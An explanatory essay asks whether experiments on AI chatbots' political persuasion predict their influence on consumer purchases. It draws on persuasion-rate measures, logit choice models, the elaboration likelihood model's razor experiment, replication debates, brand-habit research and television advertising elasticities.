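# Do experiments on AI political persuasion predict what chatbots can do to purchases?

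## The question and how persuasion is measured

Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to argue for the rival party's candidate when a loyal party voter asks about an election, and for an unfamiliar brand when a shopper asks which toothpaste to buy. Researchers know much more about the first case and have little evidence on what people choose to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out that work on persuasion by large language models (the systems behind chatbots) has mostly dealt with opinions on social and political issues, measured by questionnaire.

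The question is whether the political results can usefully predict how much chatbots influence purchases, especially cheap and routine ones, and if they mislead, in which direction. The political results may understate this influence because shoppers have almost none of the loyalties that voters defend. But arguments only persuade people who attend to them, and someone who thinks about toothpaste for ten seconds may ignore the arguments and buy the usual tube. In that case, the political results overstate the influence.

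Research comparing political and consumer persuasion predates chatbots. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a survey of the evidence in economics and neighbouring fields, compares studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors. It defines a persuasive communication as a message from someone with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The definition includes facts and emotional appeals but excludes payments and coercion.

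### Three meanings of transfer

A political finding could "transfer" to purchases in three ways. The effect could be the same size, so that a conversation that moves a tenth of voters would also move about a tenth of shoppers. The mechanism could be the same, so that if voters change their minds because the chatbot supplies facts, shoppers do too. Or the ranking of methods could be the same, so that the script or model that works best in politics also sells best.

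One kind of transfer can hold without the others. If a chatbot persuaded few voters but many shoppers, and did both by supplying facts, the mechanism would transfer but the size of the effect would not. A regulator who wants to know how much harm a sales chatbot could do needs the size to transfer, while a firm choosing between two scripts needs only the ranking to transfer.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes much the same questions for a shorter step, from political attitudes to political actions. Even there, the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed actions most. Some rankings do also hold for actions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's advantage over human persuaders extended from attitudes to donations of real money.

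Generalizing from votes to toothpaste purchases is a bigger step. The political scientist Druckman, who finds few general results in the persuasion literature, sorts its studies by actors, treatments, outcomes and settings. In the example above, the same chatbot speaks in both conversations, but the topic, outcome and setting differ. If the effect is larger in one conversation, any of those differences could be the reason.

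### Involvement and prior preference

The most important differences between the voter and the shopper are in involvement and prior preference. Involvement is how much a decision matters to the person making it, and so how much careful thought (psychologists call it elaboration) they give it. Prior preference is what the person favours before anyone tries to persuade them, and it can be strong or weak. Everyday decisions include all four combinations of high or low involvement and strong or weak preference, but people easily confuse the two because a settled vote combines high involvement with a strong preference.

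| | Strong prior preference | Weak prior preference |
|---|---|---|
| **High involvement** | A settled vote | A choice between unfamiliar pension funds |
| **Low involvement** | The grocery brand a household always buys | A cheap product the buyer has never seen before |

The pension saver cares a great deal about the choice but has no favourite. The household that always buys the same coffee barely thinks about it, yet habit makes it hard to persuade, as conviction does a voter. "Low-involvement purchase" therefore covers both habitual purchases and unfamiliar products, and a finding about an unfamiliar gadget may be a poor guide to coffee.

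DellaVigna and Gentzkow offer some evidence from before chatbots on how the strength of people's prior preferences affects persuasion. Most models in which persuasion works by changing beliefs predict larger effects on people who are initially less certain. One study in their survey matched households' purchases of a new yogurt to the television advertisements they had seen. Among households with little experience of the yogurt, one more advertisement a week raised purchases as much as a 10-cent price cut. Among experienced households, the effect was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In politics, people who followed public affairs closely revised their view of Ronald Reagan less after the Iran-Contra affair than others did, in part because they already knew more about his record.

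Both results fit the prediction, though neither isolates preference. An experienced yogurt buyer already knows how the product tastes and may ignore the advertisement because it contains no new information, whether or not they like the brand.

### Attitude scales and choices

Political experiments usually measure attitudes, often by asking people to rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100, while shopping experiments usually measure what people do. The sizes of their effects therefore can't be compared directly. For example, Salvi and colleagues found that the share of participants choosing a promoted book rose from 22.4% with an ordinary search page to 61.2% with a chatbot that argued for it, a difference of nearly 40 percentage points. If a political experiment found a shift of 4 points on the attitude scale, the two results would not show that chatbots are ten times as persuasive about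 books as about politics.

The 4 points are the average distance people moved, while the 40 points are the number of people out of every hundred whose choice came out differently. Converting the first measure into the second requires knowing where everyone started. Suppose 100 voters each back a candidate once their rating passes 50, and a conversation raises every rating by exactly 4. All 100 change their vote if they began at 48, but nobody does if half began at 10 and half at 90. The average shift is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself show how many people changed their vote.

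Attitudes and behaviour also do not always change together, so a study that measures only attitudes can miss an effect on behaviour. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a field experiment in which researchers gave households in northern Virginia free newspaper subscriptions before the 2005 election for governor. Receiving *The Washington Post* had no significant effect on measured political attitudes or knowledge, but it raised the share who said they had voted for the Democrat from 56.0% to 67.2%.

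### The persuasion rate

Even when two studies both count actions, a raw difference in percentage points can mislead, because the studies start from different places. If 90% of people already buy a product, no message can add more than 10 points. The measure that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use to put studies on a more equal footing is the persuasion rate: of the people not already taking the desired action, the share whom the message moves to take it. When everyone in the treated group and nobody in the control group receives the message, the formula is

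f = (yT − yC) / (1 − yC)

where yT is the share of the treated group that takes the action and yC is the share of the control group that does. If a message raises the share from 20% to 40%, then f = 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. If it raises the share from 60% to 80%, the gain is again 20 points, but only 40% of people were left to convince, so f = 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%.

Outside the laboratory many people never see the message, so the full formula also divides by the difference in exposure between the groups. This can greatly change how effects compare. The arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by about 0.4 points, while the free *Washington Post* raised the Democratic share by 11.2 points, 28 times as much. But cable availability raised the audience of Fox News by only 3.7 points, while nearly all the households offered the *Post* received it, so the persuasion rates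 are much closer, at 11.6% and about 20%.

The correction can also change which group appears more responsive. A women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months and others 12. The extra catalogues raised the share who bought anything from 33.9% to 36.7% among customers who had seldom bought before, and from 66.8% to 69.1% among frequent customers. The increase in percentage points was larger for the infrequent customers (2.8 against 2.3), but the persuasion rate was higher for the frequent customers (6.9% against 4.2%) because fewer of them would not have bought anyway.

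Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, show that the simple formula is exact only if the message drives nobody away. If the sales talk puts off some people who would have bought the product, the formula gives a lower limit. For the rise from 20% to 40%, the true rate could then lie anywhere between 25% and 50%, and for the rise from 60% to 80%, anywhere between 50% and 100%. They also argue that the version that corrects for exposure often overstates persuasion across a whole population, since the people who tune in when a channel becomes available may be easier to persuade than those who never would. They therefore call comparisons across studies generally invalid. Experiments with chatbots largely avoid the exposure problem, because the researchers assign the conversation and the participants have it on the spot, but the problem returns when someone compares those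 experiments with television advertising.

Measuring persuasion in shopping raises its own problem because people can choose to buy nothing. In an earlier version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) propose a separate persuasion rate for choices of this kind. It counts only people who would otherwise have picked a competitor, so it measures switching between brands apart from the decision to buy at all.

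No version of the rate can convert an average shift on an attitude scale, since the formula needs shares of people taking an action and the scale does not supply them. Nor can it correct for different comparison groups. Imagine a chatbot that gets 60% of shoppers to choose a brand. Against a control group that sees no promotion, where 20% choose it, the rate is 50%. Against a control group that sees an ordinary advertisement, where 40% choose it, the same chatbot scores 33%. The experiments on AI differ in just this respect: Hackenburg and colleagues compared their persuasive conversations with chatbot conversations on a neutral topic, whereas Salvi and colleagues compared theirs with a search page that already placed the promoted books near the top. (The latter also use the words "persuasion rate" for something else, the plain share of participants who chose a promoted book.)

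The persuasion rate varies with the quality of the message and with what the audience already believed, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not claim that it is constant. Voters and shoppers differ in their prior beliefs, among other things.

### A simple model of choice

A small piece of algebra shows why the starting point could matter so much. Economists often describe a choice between two options with the logit model:

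P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Here P is the probability that a person picks the promoted option, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and d is the preference gap, or how much more the person likes the promoted option than the alternative. If d is 0, the person is indifferent and P is 50%. If d is negative, they prefer the alternative. Daniel McFadden, the economist who made this family of models practical, recalls in Access Magazine the reasoning that tastes vary and that the attributes of the options, such as cost, determine the tipping point at which people switch.

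Now treat a persuasive conversation as a push that adds 0.5 to d, whoever is listening.

| Starting gap | Before the push | After the push | Gain | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = −4 (firmly prefers the alternative) | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.1 pp | 1% |
| d = 0 (indifferent) | 50% | 62% | 12.2 pp | 24% |
| d = +4 (firmly prefers the promoted option) | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 pp | 39% |

The push is the same in every row, but the indifferent person's probability rises eleven times as much as that of the person at −4. Glasgow gives the general rule in *Interpreting Discrete Choice Models*, a methods textbook: a given change has its largest effect on probabilities near 50% and its smallest on those near 0 or 100%. The persuasion rate still depends on the starting point, ranging from 1% to 39% in the last column for the same push. The catalogue figures illustrate this dependence, since the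 extra catalogues gave infrequent and frequent buyers almost the same push on this model's scale, about 0.12 and 0.11 respectively.

Group averages can hide how strongly individuals lean. Two products might each have half the market, one because every shopper is indifferent and the other because half the shoppers are at −4 and half at +4 on the log-odds scale. A push of 0.5 raises the first product's share by 12 percentage points and the second's by less than 1. A close election can resemble the second market, with voters evenly split but each almost certain how they will vote.

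The model is an assumption about how people choose, so its results follow partly from that assumption and are not evidence about chatbots. Glasgow gives an example from a survey on mosquito nets in Uganda. Exposure to a malaria education message raised predicted net use by 3.2 points for a woman in the poorest fifth of households and by 3.8 points for one in the richest. His equation gave the message the same weight for both women. The effects differed because the poorer woman was already more likely to use a net, which put her on a flatter part of the curve.

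The table also assumes that the conversation gives everyone the same push, which may be wrong because people differ in how involved they are. A shopper who skims the chatbot's reply may receive a much weaker push than a voter who argues back for ten minutes. If the shopper is indifferent, a push of only 0.1 still raises the probability of buying by 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the entrenched voter's gain from a push of 0.5. Under this model, the voter moves further only if the push on the indifferent shopper is less than a tenth of the push on the voter. If the shopper instead has a firm habit and starts at −4 like the voter, any loss of attention makes the chatbot's effect on the purchase smaller than its effect on the vote.

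## The disposable razor experiment: involvement and persuasion

Early psychology research on how attention affects persuasion mostly used public issues, such as capital punishment. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann used an advertisement for a disposable razor to test whether those results would also hold for products.

### The experiment

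The researchers gave 160 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements to read at their own pace. Ten were real. The sixth was for Edge, a razor the researchers had made up, so none of the students could already like or dislike it.

Half the students expected to choose a brand of disposable razor as a free gift at the end, and read that the Edge razor would soon be test-marketed in their own city. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste, and read that Edge was being test-marketed only on the East Coast. The razor therefore mattered more to the first group. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random because people who already care about razors probably also know more about them and have firmer opinions.

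The advertisement also varied in its arguments and pictures. The strong version claimed, among other things, that the blade gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor and that the handle would not slip. The weak version claimed that the razor floated in water and came in various sizes, shapes and colours. The pictures showed either two popular sports stars or two middle-aged residents of Bakersfield, California. Most people in a pretest considered fame irrelevant to a razor's quality, so the stars could only work as a simple cue. Students then rated the razor from −4 to +4.

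| Version of the advertisement | Low involvement | High involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments, ordinary people | −0.12 | −1.10 |
| Weak arguments, celebrities | 1.21 | −1.36 |
| Strong arguments, ordinary people | 0.96 | 1.98 |
| Strong arguments, celebrities | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Among the involved students, replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised the average rating by about 3.1 points, while celebrities made no significant difference. Among the uninvolved students, strong arguments added only 0.9 points and celebrities added 1.1. A company that tested its advertisements only on involved people would have concluded that celebrities were a waste of money. The ranking of the two methods did not transfer from one group to the other, even though the product and the medium were the same.

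The strength of the arguments affected the involved students more than the uninvolved ones. Involved students liked the razor more than uninvolved students did when the arguments were strong (1.9 against 1.4), and much less when they were weak (−1.2 against 0.5). Every student saw some version of the advertisement, so the experiment can compare the versions but can't show how much any version changed opinions overall.

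### From liking the razor to buying it

The students also rated how likely they were to buy Edge the next time they needed a razor, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely). Strong arguments raised the average from 1.68 to 2.23, with a larger effect among the involved students. The celebrities had no significant effect on this rating, even though they had made uninvolved students like the razor more. Measuring only attitudes would not have revealed this gap between liking the razor and intending to buy it.

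Attitudes also predicted intentions less well among uninvolved students. The correlation was 0.59 at high involvement and 0.36 at low involvement, so attitudes accounted for about 35% of the variation in intentions in the first group and 13% in the second. The difference between the correlations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers measured intentions with a questionnaire and did not measure what anyone bought.

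"Low involvement" here means that the students did not expect to choose a razor. Petty and colleagues give the example of a refrigerator advertisement, which someone about to buy a refrigerator may study and everyone else will barely notice. Someone who asks a chatbot which toothpaste to buy is about to choose one, and in that respect resembles the involved students. Those students paid close attention to the arguments even though they were choosing a cheap disposable razor that they would get for free, so a low price alone may not make people ignore a sales pitch. But the students were sitting in a quiet classroom with little else to do, unlike most people buying toothpaste.

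### The elaboration likelihood model

The experiment was a test of the elaboration likelihood model, a general theory of how messages change attitudes. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, start from the assumption that people want their attitudes to be correct but can't examine every message they receive. Whether someone thinks carefully about a message depends on two conditions:

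- **Motivation.** The person needs a reason to think about it, for example because the outcome affects them or because they enjoy thinking.
- **Ability.** The person needs to understand the message, know enough to judge it and be free of distractions.

If both conditions hold, the person takes the central route and weighs the arguments. Their attitude improves if the message leaves them with more favourable thoughts than before, and worsens if it leaves them with more unfavourable ones. If either condition is missing, a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert speaker, may still change their mind through the peripheral route. Without a cue, they keep their old attitude. The routes are the two ends of a scale, and cues matter less as people examine the arguments more closely.

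People can think carefully and still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo describe a couple choosing their first mortgage, who want the best loan but do not mind which bank provides it. They contrast the couple with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents, who badly want one answer to be true. A pension saver resembles the couple, while a loyal party voter is closer to the parents. Both may think hard about what a chatbot tells them, but the voter is more likely to look for objections.

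The same feature of a message can also persuade in different ways. In an earlier experiment with a shampoo advertisement, attractive models influenced involved and uninvolved students equally. Petty and colleagues suggest that the models' hair served as evidence that the shampoo worked. Even the number of arguments can be a cue, because uninvolved people may assume that a product with many arguments in its favour must be good. When people are moderately involved, the speaker's identity can help them decide whether the message is worth thinking about.

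Under the model, attitudes that come from weighing arguments should also last longer, resist later attacks better and influence behaviour more than attitudes that come from cues. Petty and Cacioppo argue that thinking through an argument means repeatedly comparing it with existing beliefs, which ties the new attitude to them and makes it easier to recall. People may also feel more confident in an opinion when they remember having thought about it.

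Whether persuasion lasts probably matters more for votes than for purchases. A voter persuaded by a chatbot in September has to stay persuaded until November, but a shopper can buy the product seconds after reading the reply. A weak, temporary change of attitude could be enough for a sale. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that reminding people of a cue often, through repeated advertising, may be enough to sell some products.

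### What makes an attitude entrenched

Psychologists who study attitude strength try to explain why some attitudes survive persuasion better than others. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who helped to organise this research, define a strong attitude as one that lasts, resists change and influences both thinking and behaviour. Attitudes tend to be stronger when people consider the subject important, feel certain, know a lot about it and can recall their opinion quickly. Extreme attitudes and those formed through careful thought also tend to be stronger.

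A committed voter's view of a presidential candidate often has most of these features. The voter has heard the other side's arguments and has answers ready. Most people's opinion of a toothpaste brand has few of these features, though habit may still keep them buying it.

The students who expected to choose a razor were involved but had no opinion of Edge to defend, so their ratings depended heavily on the quality of the arguments. If the researchers had used a brand the students had bought and liked for years, the involved students might have examined the arguments just as closely and rejected more of them.

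### Predictions for chatbots

The model supports both predictions about chatbots and purchases. Shoppers' weak preferences should make them easier to persuade than voters, but their inattention should make them harder to persuade.

In the razor experiment, better arguments made more than three times as much difference among involved students as among uninvolved ones. This suggests that if chatbots change political opinions mainly by giving good arguments, they would be much less persuasive to people who don't read the arguments.

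The chatbot's apparent expertise could persuade that person anyway. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, gave students strong or weak arguments from a source with either more or less expertise. Students were influenced more by the source's expertise when the issue had little to do with them, and more by the quality of the arguments when it affected them personally. A fluent reply with ten reasons to buy a toothpaste might therefore persuade someone who reads none of them, because the list makes the chatbot look expert.

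Sounding confident may add a little to this effect. One theory held that surprise makes consumers pay attention, so experts persuade better when they sound unsure and non-experts when they sound certain. Løhre and colleagues retested this theory in 2024 and found no support for it, according to FORRT's entry on *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* in an online atlas of replications. Experts were somewhat more persuasive when they sounded certain, by about 0.28 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range ran from almost zero to about half a standard deviation.

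A conversation might also make people think more. Someone who has to answer a chatbot's questions about sensitive teeth can't ignore the subject as easily as someone looking at a poster. If the conversation gets an uninvolved shopper involved, a chatbot should sell more with good arguments but less with bad ones, since the involved students reacted badly to the ad that said the razor floated.

### Does conversation make AI more persuasive?

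In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested whether interaction makes AI more persuasive in politics. They ran two online experiments in the United States in May 2024, one with 1,862 participants on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, or for one side if the participant was neutral.

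The researchers compared four ways of persuading people:

- a single generic message
- a single message adapted to the participant's background and views
- a conversation of six turns in which the model argued its case directly
- a conversation of six turns in which the model asked questions and encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change their minds, a technique from counselling called motivational interviewing

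Participants in the control groups either talked with the model about board games or read a message about them.

The first three methods worked about equally well, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected it to have the largest effect and the generic message the smallest. On immigration, motivational interviewing had no significant effect on attitudes. The AI messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale, and support for a candidate with the same position changed by a similar amount. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences between methods of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a small advantage for conversation, but probably not a large one.

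Differences in the arguments probably don't explain why conversation added so little. The researchers had another model summarise each participant's message or conversation in one sentence, and the main arguments were similar across the four methods. The weak result for motivational interviewing fits the idea that information accounts for much of the persuasion, because the model had instructions not to introduce new arguments in those conversations.

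Perhaps conversation did make people think more, but they used the extra thought to defend their opinions. If so, conversation should have worked better on participants who began neutral and had no opinion to defend. Argyle and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods in that group either. But each method had only about 80 to 100 neutral participants in each study, too few to rule out a modest advantage.

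Another possibility is that the participants were already paying attention. The researchers chose their survey company partly because its participants were attentive, and they paid each participant $3. A conversation that makes people concentrate adds little if they already read a single message carefully. It adds more for a shopper who would otherwise ignore the message, so conversation could matter more in shopping than it did in this experiment.

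Argyle and colleagues add that the conversations were short and that longer or repeated ones might work differently. They also measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so they did not test the model's prediction that extra thought makes a change last. British researchers have also compared conversations with static messages in experiments on political persuasion.

### Objections to the model

Critics complain that the model can explain almost any result. Researchers can call an attractive speaker a cue if the speaker persuades uninvolved people, and an argument if the same speaker persuades involved people. In the shampoo experiment, for example, Petty and Cacioppo had expected the endorsers' looks to matter less to involved students, and they explained the contrary result only after seeing it. Researchers also usually identify strong arguments by testing which ones produce favourable thoughts,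 so a company can't use the model to work out in advance what its chatbot should argue.

The defence is that researchers can determine a feature's role before they run the experiment. Petty and colleagues did this by checking that people considered fame irrelevant to the razor's quality, and they correctly predicted the results for both arguments and celebrities. Predictions about chatbots would need the same preparation. For example, before claiming that a chatbot's expertise works as a cue, researchers would have to find out whether shoppers regard it as good evidence about the product, since a person who knows nothing about toothpaste may have sensible reasons to trust an expert.

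Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson go further and argue that persuasion has only one route. In their view, a speaker's expertise and a claim about a blade are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. They argue that cues and arguments seemed to work differently in experiments because the cues were usually short and simple while the arguments were long and complicated. The razor experiment fits this description, since recognising a tennis star takes a moment and reading five claims about a razor takes longer. When Kruglanski and Thompson gave people long, complicated information about a speaker's expertise, it had more influence on those who were involved.

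Supporters of the two-route model reply that it never treated all speakers as cues and all text as arguments. Petty and colleagues made this point in 1983, noting that a picture of a kitten in a tissue advertisement can be an argument that the tissues are soft. They also found that the involved students recognised and liked the celebrities as much as the other students did, so they had not been too busy reading to notice them. Their liking for the celebrities did not affect their view of the razor.

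However, the experiment offers little direct evidence about what the students were thinking. When asked to list their thoughts about the razor, they listed only about one each, and neither involvement nor the version of the advertisement changed these results. Involved students also remembered no more of the arguments than uninvolved ones. Petty and colleagues suspect that they asked for the thoughts too late, after the students had read all twelve advertisements. The claim that involved students elaborated more therefore rests mainly on their ratings.

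The two theories have different implications for a company writing a sales script. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, an inattentive shopper may respond to an argument if it is short, such as "the same ingredients at half the price". The razor results are consistent with this, since strong arguments had a significant effect on uninvolved students.

### Replications

A related experiment, also from 1983, found that the quality of arguments made more difference to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, much as it had for involved students in the razor experiment. Later attempts to repeat that related experiment suggest that the effect of careful thought may be smaller than the razor results imply.

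Psychologists tested this again in *Many Labs 3* (2016), a project that repeated ten known findings with students from 20 university participant pools and an online sample. According to FORRT's entry on *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, the 2,365 participants found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, with argument quality accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. But the difference was not reliably larger for people who enjoy thinking.

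Luttrell, Petty and Xu replied in 2017 that the replication had used poor methods. For instance, it measured need for cognition with only six questions, while earlier versions of the scale had 18 or more. They compared the replication's procedure with an improved one, and only the improved one reproduced the original result.

In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017), Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues then tested that reply with 1,219 people at nine locations. The improved procedure again produced the original pattern, but the effect explained about 2% of the variation, much less than Luttrell and colleagues had found. They also could not confirm that the improved procedure worked better than the one in *Many Labs 3*, but they still recommend using the improved one, with large samples.

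The effect seems to exist, but poor methods don't clearly explain why the earlier replication missed it. Blaming a failed replication on its methods has often proved wrong for other experiments too. The Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well* describes a project that repeated failed replications with revised procedures. The results were typically still inconsistent with the original studies.

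None of this directly tests the razor experiment, which changed how much the product mattered to people and did not depend on their personalities. But the razor experiment had only 20 students for each version of the advertisement at each level of involvement, and small studies often exaggerate effects. If the effect of a good argument depends less on attention than the razor ratings suggest, a chatbot that relies on arguments would lose less of its influence when shoppers are distracted.

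## Supermarket brands: weak preferences and strong habits

Supermarket shoppers mostly choose between brands they know, unlike the students who rated an invented razor. Levine and Seiler found in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (2022), which used American purchase records, that households bought the same brand as last time on about two thirds of their trips for bottled water and orange juice, and on 69% of their trips for margarine.

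Supermarket products are cheap and few people think about them for long, yet buyers choose the same brand again far more often than they would if they picked at random. Whether this makes them hard to persuade depends partly on why they keep buying the same brand.

### Taste or habit

A household might buy the same brand of water every week because it likes that brand best, or because it bought it last week and sees no reason to reconsider. Economists call the second cause state dependence: buying a brand once makes people more likely to buy it again. A chatbot that gets someone to switch brands once would then also gain some later purchases, whereas people with a stable preference will go back to their old brand next time.

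To measure the habit, economists add a loyalty term to the kind of choice model described earlier. In a simple version, the appeal of a brand to a household on one shopping trip is

u = δ + γL − αp + ε

Here δ is the household's lasting taste for the brand, p is the price, and ε represents chance influences on the day. L is 1 if the household bought the brand last time and 0 if not, so γ is the strength of the habit.

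Dividing γ by α gives the habit's value in money. Suppose γ is 0.6 and α is 2, so each extra dollar on the price lowers u by 2. Having bought a brand last time is then worth 30 cents, and a rival that the household otherwise likes equally well has to be 30 cents cheaper to be as attractive. Actual habits may be worth a sizeable share of the price. Osborne (2010), in *Consumer learning, switching costs, and heterogeneity*, estimated that the cost of switching was roughly 30% of the price of a package for one frequently bought type of product.

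Taste and habit are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same purchases. Levine and Seiler simulated shoppers who each had a favourite among three products. In one version, shoppers had no habit and the favourite had an advantage of 1.67 in the model's units. In the other, the advantage was 1, but buying a product added 0.67 to its appeal next time. Both sets of shoppers repeated their last purchase about 65% of the time.

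Researchers have usually used discounts to separate taste from habit. When a rival brand is on sale, some households switch to it. When the sale ends, households that follow their taste should return to their old brand immediately, while those that follow habit should stay with the new one for a while. The statistical model also has to let tastes vary widely between households, or strong tastes will look like habits.

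Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, allowed for such differences and still found that past purchases affected later ones. They also found that temporary changes in taste lasting several shopping trips did not explain the result. The possible causes they considered included loyalty that grows out of buying or using a brand and the effort of searching for alternatives.

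The size of the habit is less certain than its presence in these models. Purchase records begin at an arbitrary date, when households already have habits, so researchers have to make an assumption about what came before. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) found that a wrong assumption can throw off the estimated habit by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the records cover a fairly long period. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) assumed less about the form of people's tastes and calculated a range for the strength of brand loyalty instead of a single figure.

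### When the usual brand runs out

Levine and Seiler used hurricanes to study brand switching that was not caused by discounts. Before a storm, people stock up on bottled water, so shops run out of some brands and households have to take what is left. They identified 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, and in their main analysis they followed 2,201 affected households that often bought bottled water.

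Around the time of a storm, the share of brands that were new to the household rose from about 20% to 30%. Households then went straight back to their earlier pattern. Their first purchase after the storm matched their last one before it about as often as any two successive purchases did in normal times. If habit mattered, some households should have stayed with the new brand for several weeks.

When Levine and Seiler used the older, discount-based method on bottled water, they found a habit large enough that it should have shown up in the hurricane data. They suspect this method is misleading because a brand on sale may also get more advertising or a better place on the shelf. If these outlast the sale, people who keep buying the brand because of them will appear to have formed a habit.

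The hurricane data have weaknesses too. Levine and Seiler could not see which shops had run out of which brands, so they inferred it from what people bought. The timing supports this inference, since households did not try more new brands in the week they started stocking up but did in the next two weeks, when shelves were more likely to be bare. Brands of water also taste similar, so people may have less to get used to when they switch than they would with coffee.

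Most households also went without their usual brand only once. Levine and Seiler contrast this with an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands and left them in short supply for several weeks. Afterwards, those brands had lower market shares than before, and smaller brands had gained share.

Years of buying a brand seem to leave a lasting preference. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied people who had moved within the United States, because movers see the same shelves and prices as their new neighbours but may have grown used to different brands elsewhere. Preferences formed by past experience were highly persistent and explained 40% of the differences in brands' market shares between places. The other 60% presumably reflects local conditions, such as prices and what the shops stock, which change as soon as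 someone moves.

These results are compatible if preferences build up slowly. In that case, a chatbot that persuaded someone once to buy another brand of water would sell little more than one pack, but one that recommended the same brand every week for years might change what the household likes.

### How far a regular buyer is from a rival brand

Repeat purchases give a rough idea of how easily a chatbot could change a regular buyer's choice. In a simple model, a shopper chooses between only two brands, with the same probabilities on every trip. If P is the chance of choosing the favourite, the chance of buying the same brand twice in a row is P² + (1 − P)². In this model, the 66% repeat rate observed for bottled water implies that P is about 78%.

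In the logit model, the other brand is then 1.3 below the favourite, and a push of 0.5 raises its chance of being chosen from 22% to 31%. That gain of nearly 10 percentage points is close to the 12 points for an indifferent shopper and much larger than the 1 point for a voter who firmly prefers the other candidate.

But supermarkets usually sell more than two brands. If ten rivals share the remaining purchases equally, the favourite gets about 81% and each rival about 2%. Each rival is then about 3.8 below the favourite, close to the voter's gap of 4, and the same push gains it only about 1 percentage point. So a shopper with the same rate of repeat buying could be easy to move or about as hard to move as a partisan, depending largely on whether the chatbot promotes their second choice or a brand they hardly ever buy.

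The model treats the seldom-bought brand and the rival candidate alike, but people may pass over them for different reasons. A shopper, unlike the voter, may never have noticed the alternative, and learning that it exists and costs less could be a much bigger push than 0.5.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) measured how much television advertising affected sales of 288 large, mostly established brands in American shops from 2010 to 2014. The study matched records of who saw which advertisements with weekly sales in 12,671 stores.

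Companies advertise most where and when they expect people to buy, so sales and advertising would rise together even if the advertising did nothing. Shapiro and colleagues got around this by relying on how television stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy up to 80% of it well in advance, and agencies buy large blocks and divide them among clients, so the exact week an advertisement runs in a given city is partly accidental. They compared sales in the same store in weeks with more and less advertising, after allowing for prices, seasons and national trends. As a check, they compared counties on either side of the border between two television markets, and the results were almost the same.

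The results are advertising elasticities, meaning the percentage by which sales rise, now and later, when advertising rises by 1%. If the elasticity is β, permanently doubling advertising multiplies sales by about 2^β. At the median elasticity of 0.014, that multiplier is 1.0097, so sales rise by about 1%.

| Position among the 288 brands | Elasticity | Change in sales if advertising doubles |
|---|---|---|
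| 10th percentile | −0.041 | −2.8% |
| 25th percentile | −0.008 | −0.6% |
| Median | 0.014 | +1.0% |
| 75th percentile | 0.043 | +3.0% |
| 90th percentile | 0.092 | +6.6% |

The effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 66% of the brands, significantly positive for 26% and significantly negative for 7%. The insignificant results don't seem to be mainly due to data too noisy to detect a real effect. Among brands whose data had at least a 50% chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05, the estimates were closer to zero, and the 90th percentile fell to 0.043.

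At the median effect, a brand with the sample's median annual sales ($341 million) and median television budget ($10.5 million) would gain about $3.3 million in sales by doubling that budget. If the manufacturer keeps 30% of those sales, it earns back about $1 million of the extra spending and loses the other $9.5 million. Shapiro and colleagues calculate that, for more than 80% of the brands, advertising in a typical week cost more than it earned.

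These elasticities are much lower than earlier estimates. Reviews of published studies had put the average above 0.15, but such reviews can overstate the average if journals prefer to publish large effects. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied the advertisements households saw on cable television found an average of 0.05 for established products, about twice the new average of 0.023.

Doubling is also too large a change to test well with these data. After the researchers allowed for place, season and national trends, the median brand's accumulated advertising varied by only about 3% around its average. The example assumes that a relationship found in these small variations also holds for a doubling.

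Buyers of these brands still responded to price. The median price elasticity was about −1.6, so a 10% price cut raised sales by roughly 18%. Some of the extra sales may have come from buyers stocking up on a brand they already used, but sales of familiar products can still respond strongly to what people find in the shop.

### Does advertising persuade or reinforce?

Economists have long disagreed about whether advertising changes what people want, tells them facts they lacked, or makes a product more enjoyable to use. The marketing researcher Andrew Ehrenberg argued instead that advertising for established brands mainly reinforces existing buying habits by reminding customers of a brand they already use, and that it seldom converts a rival's customers.

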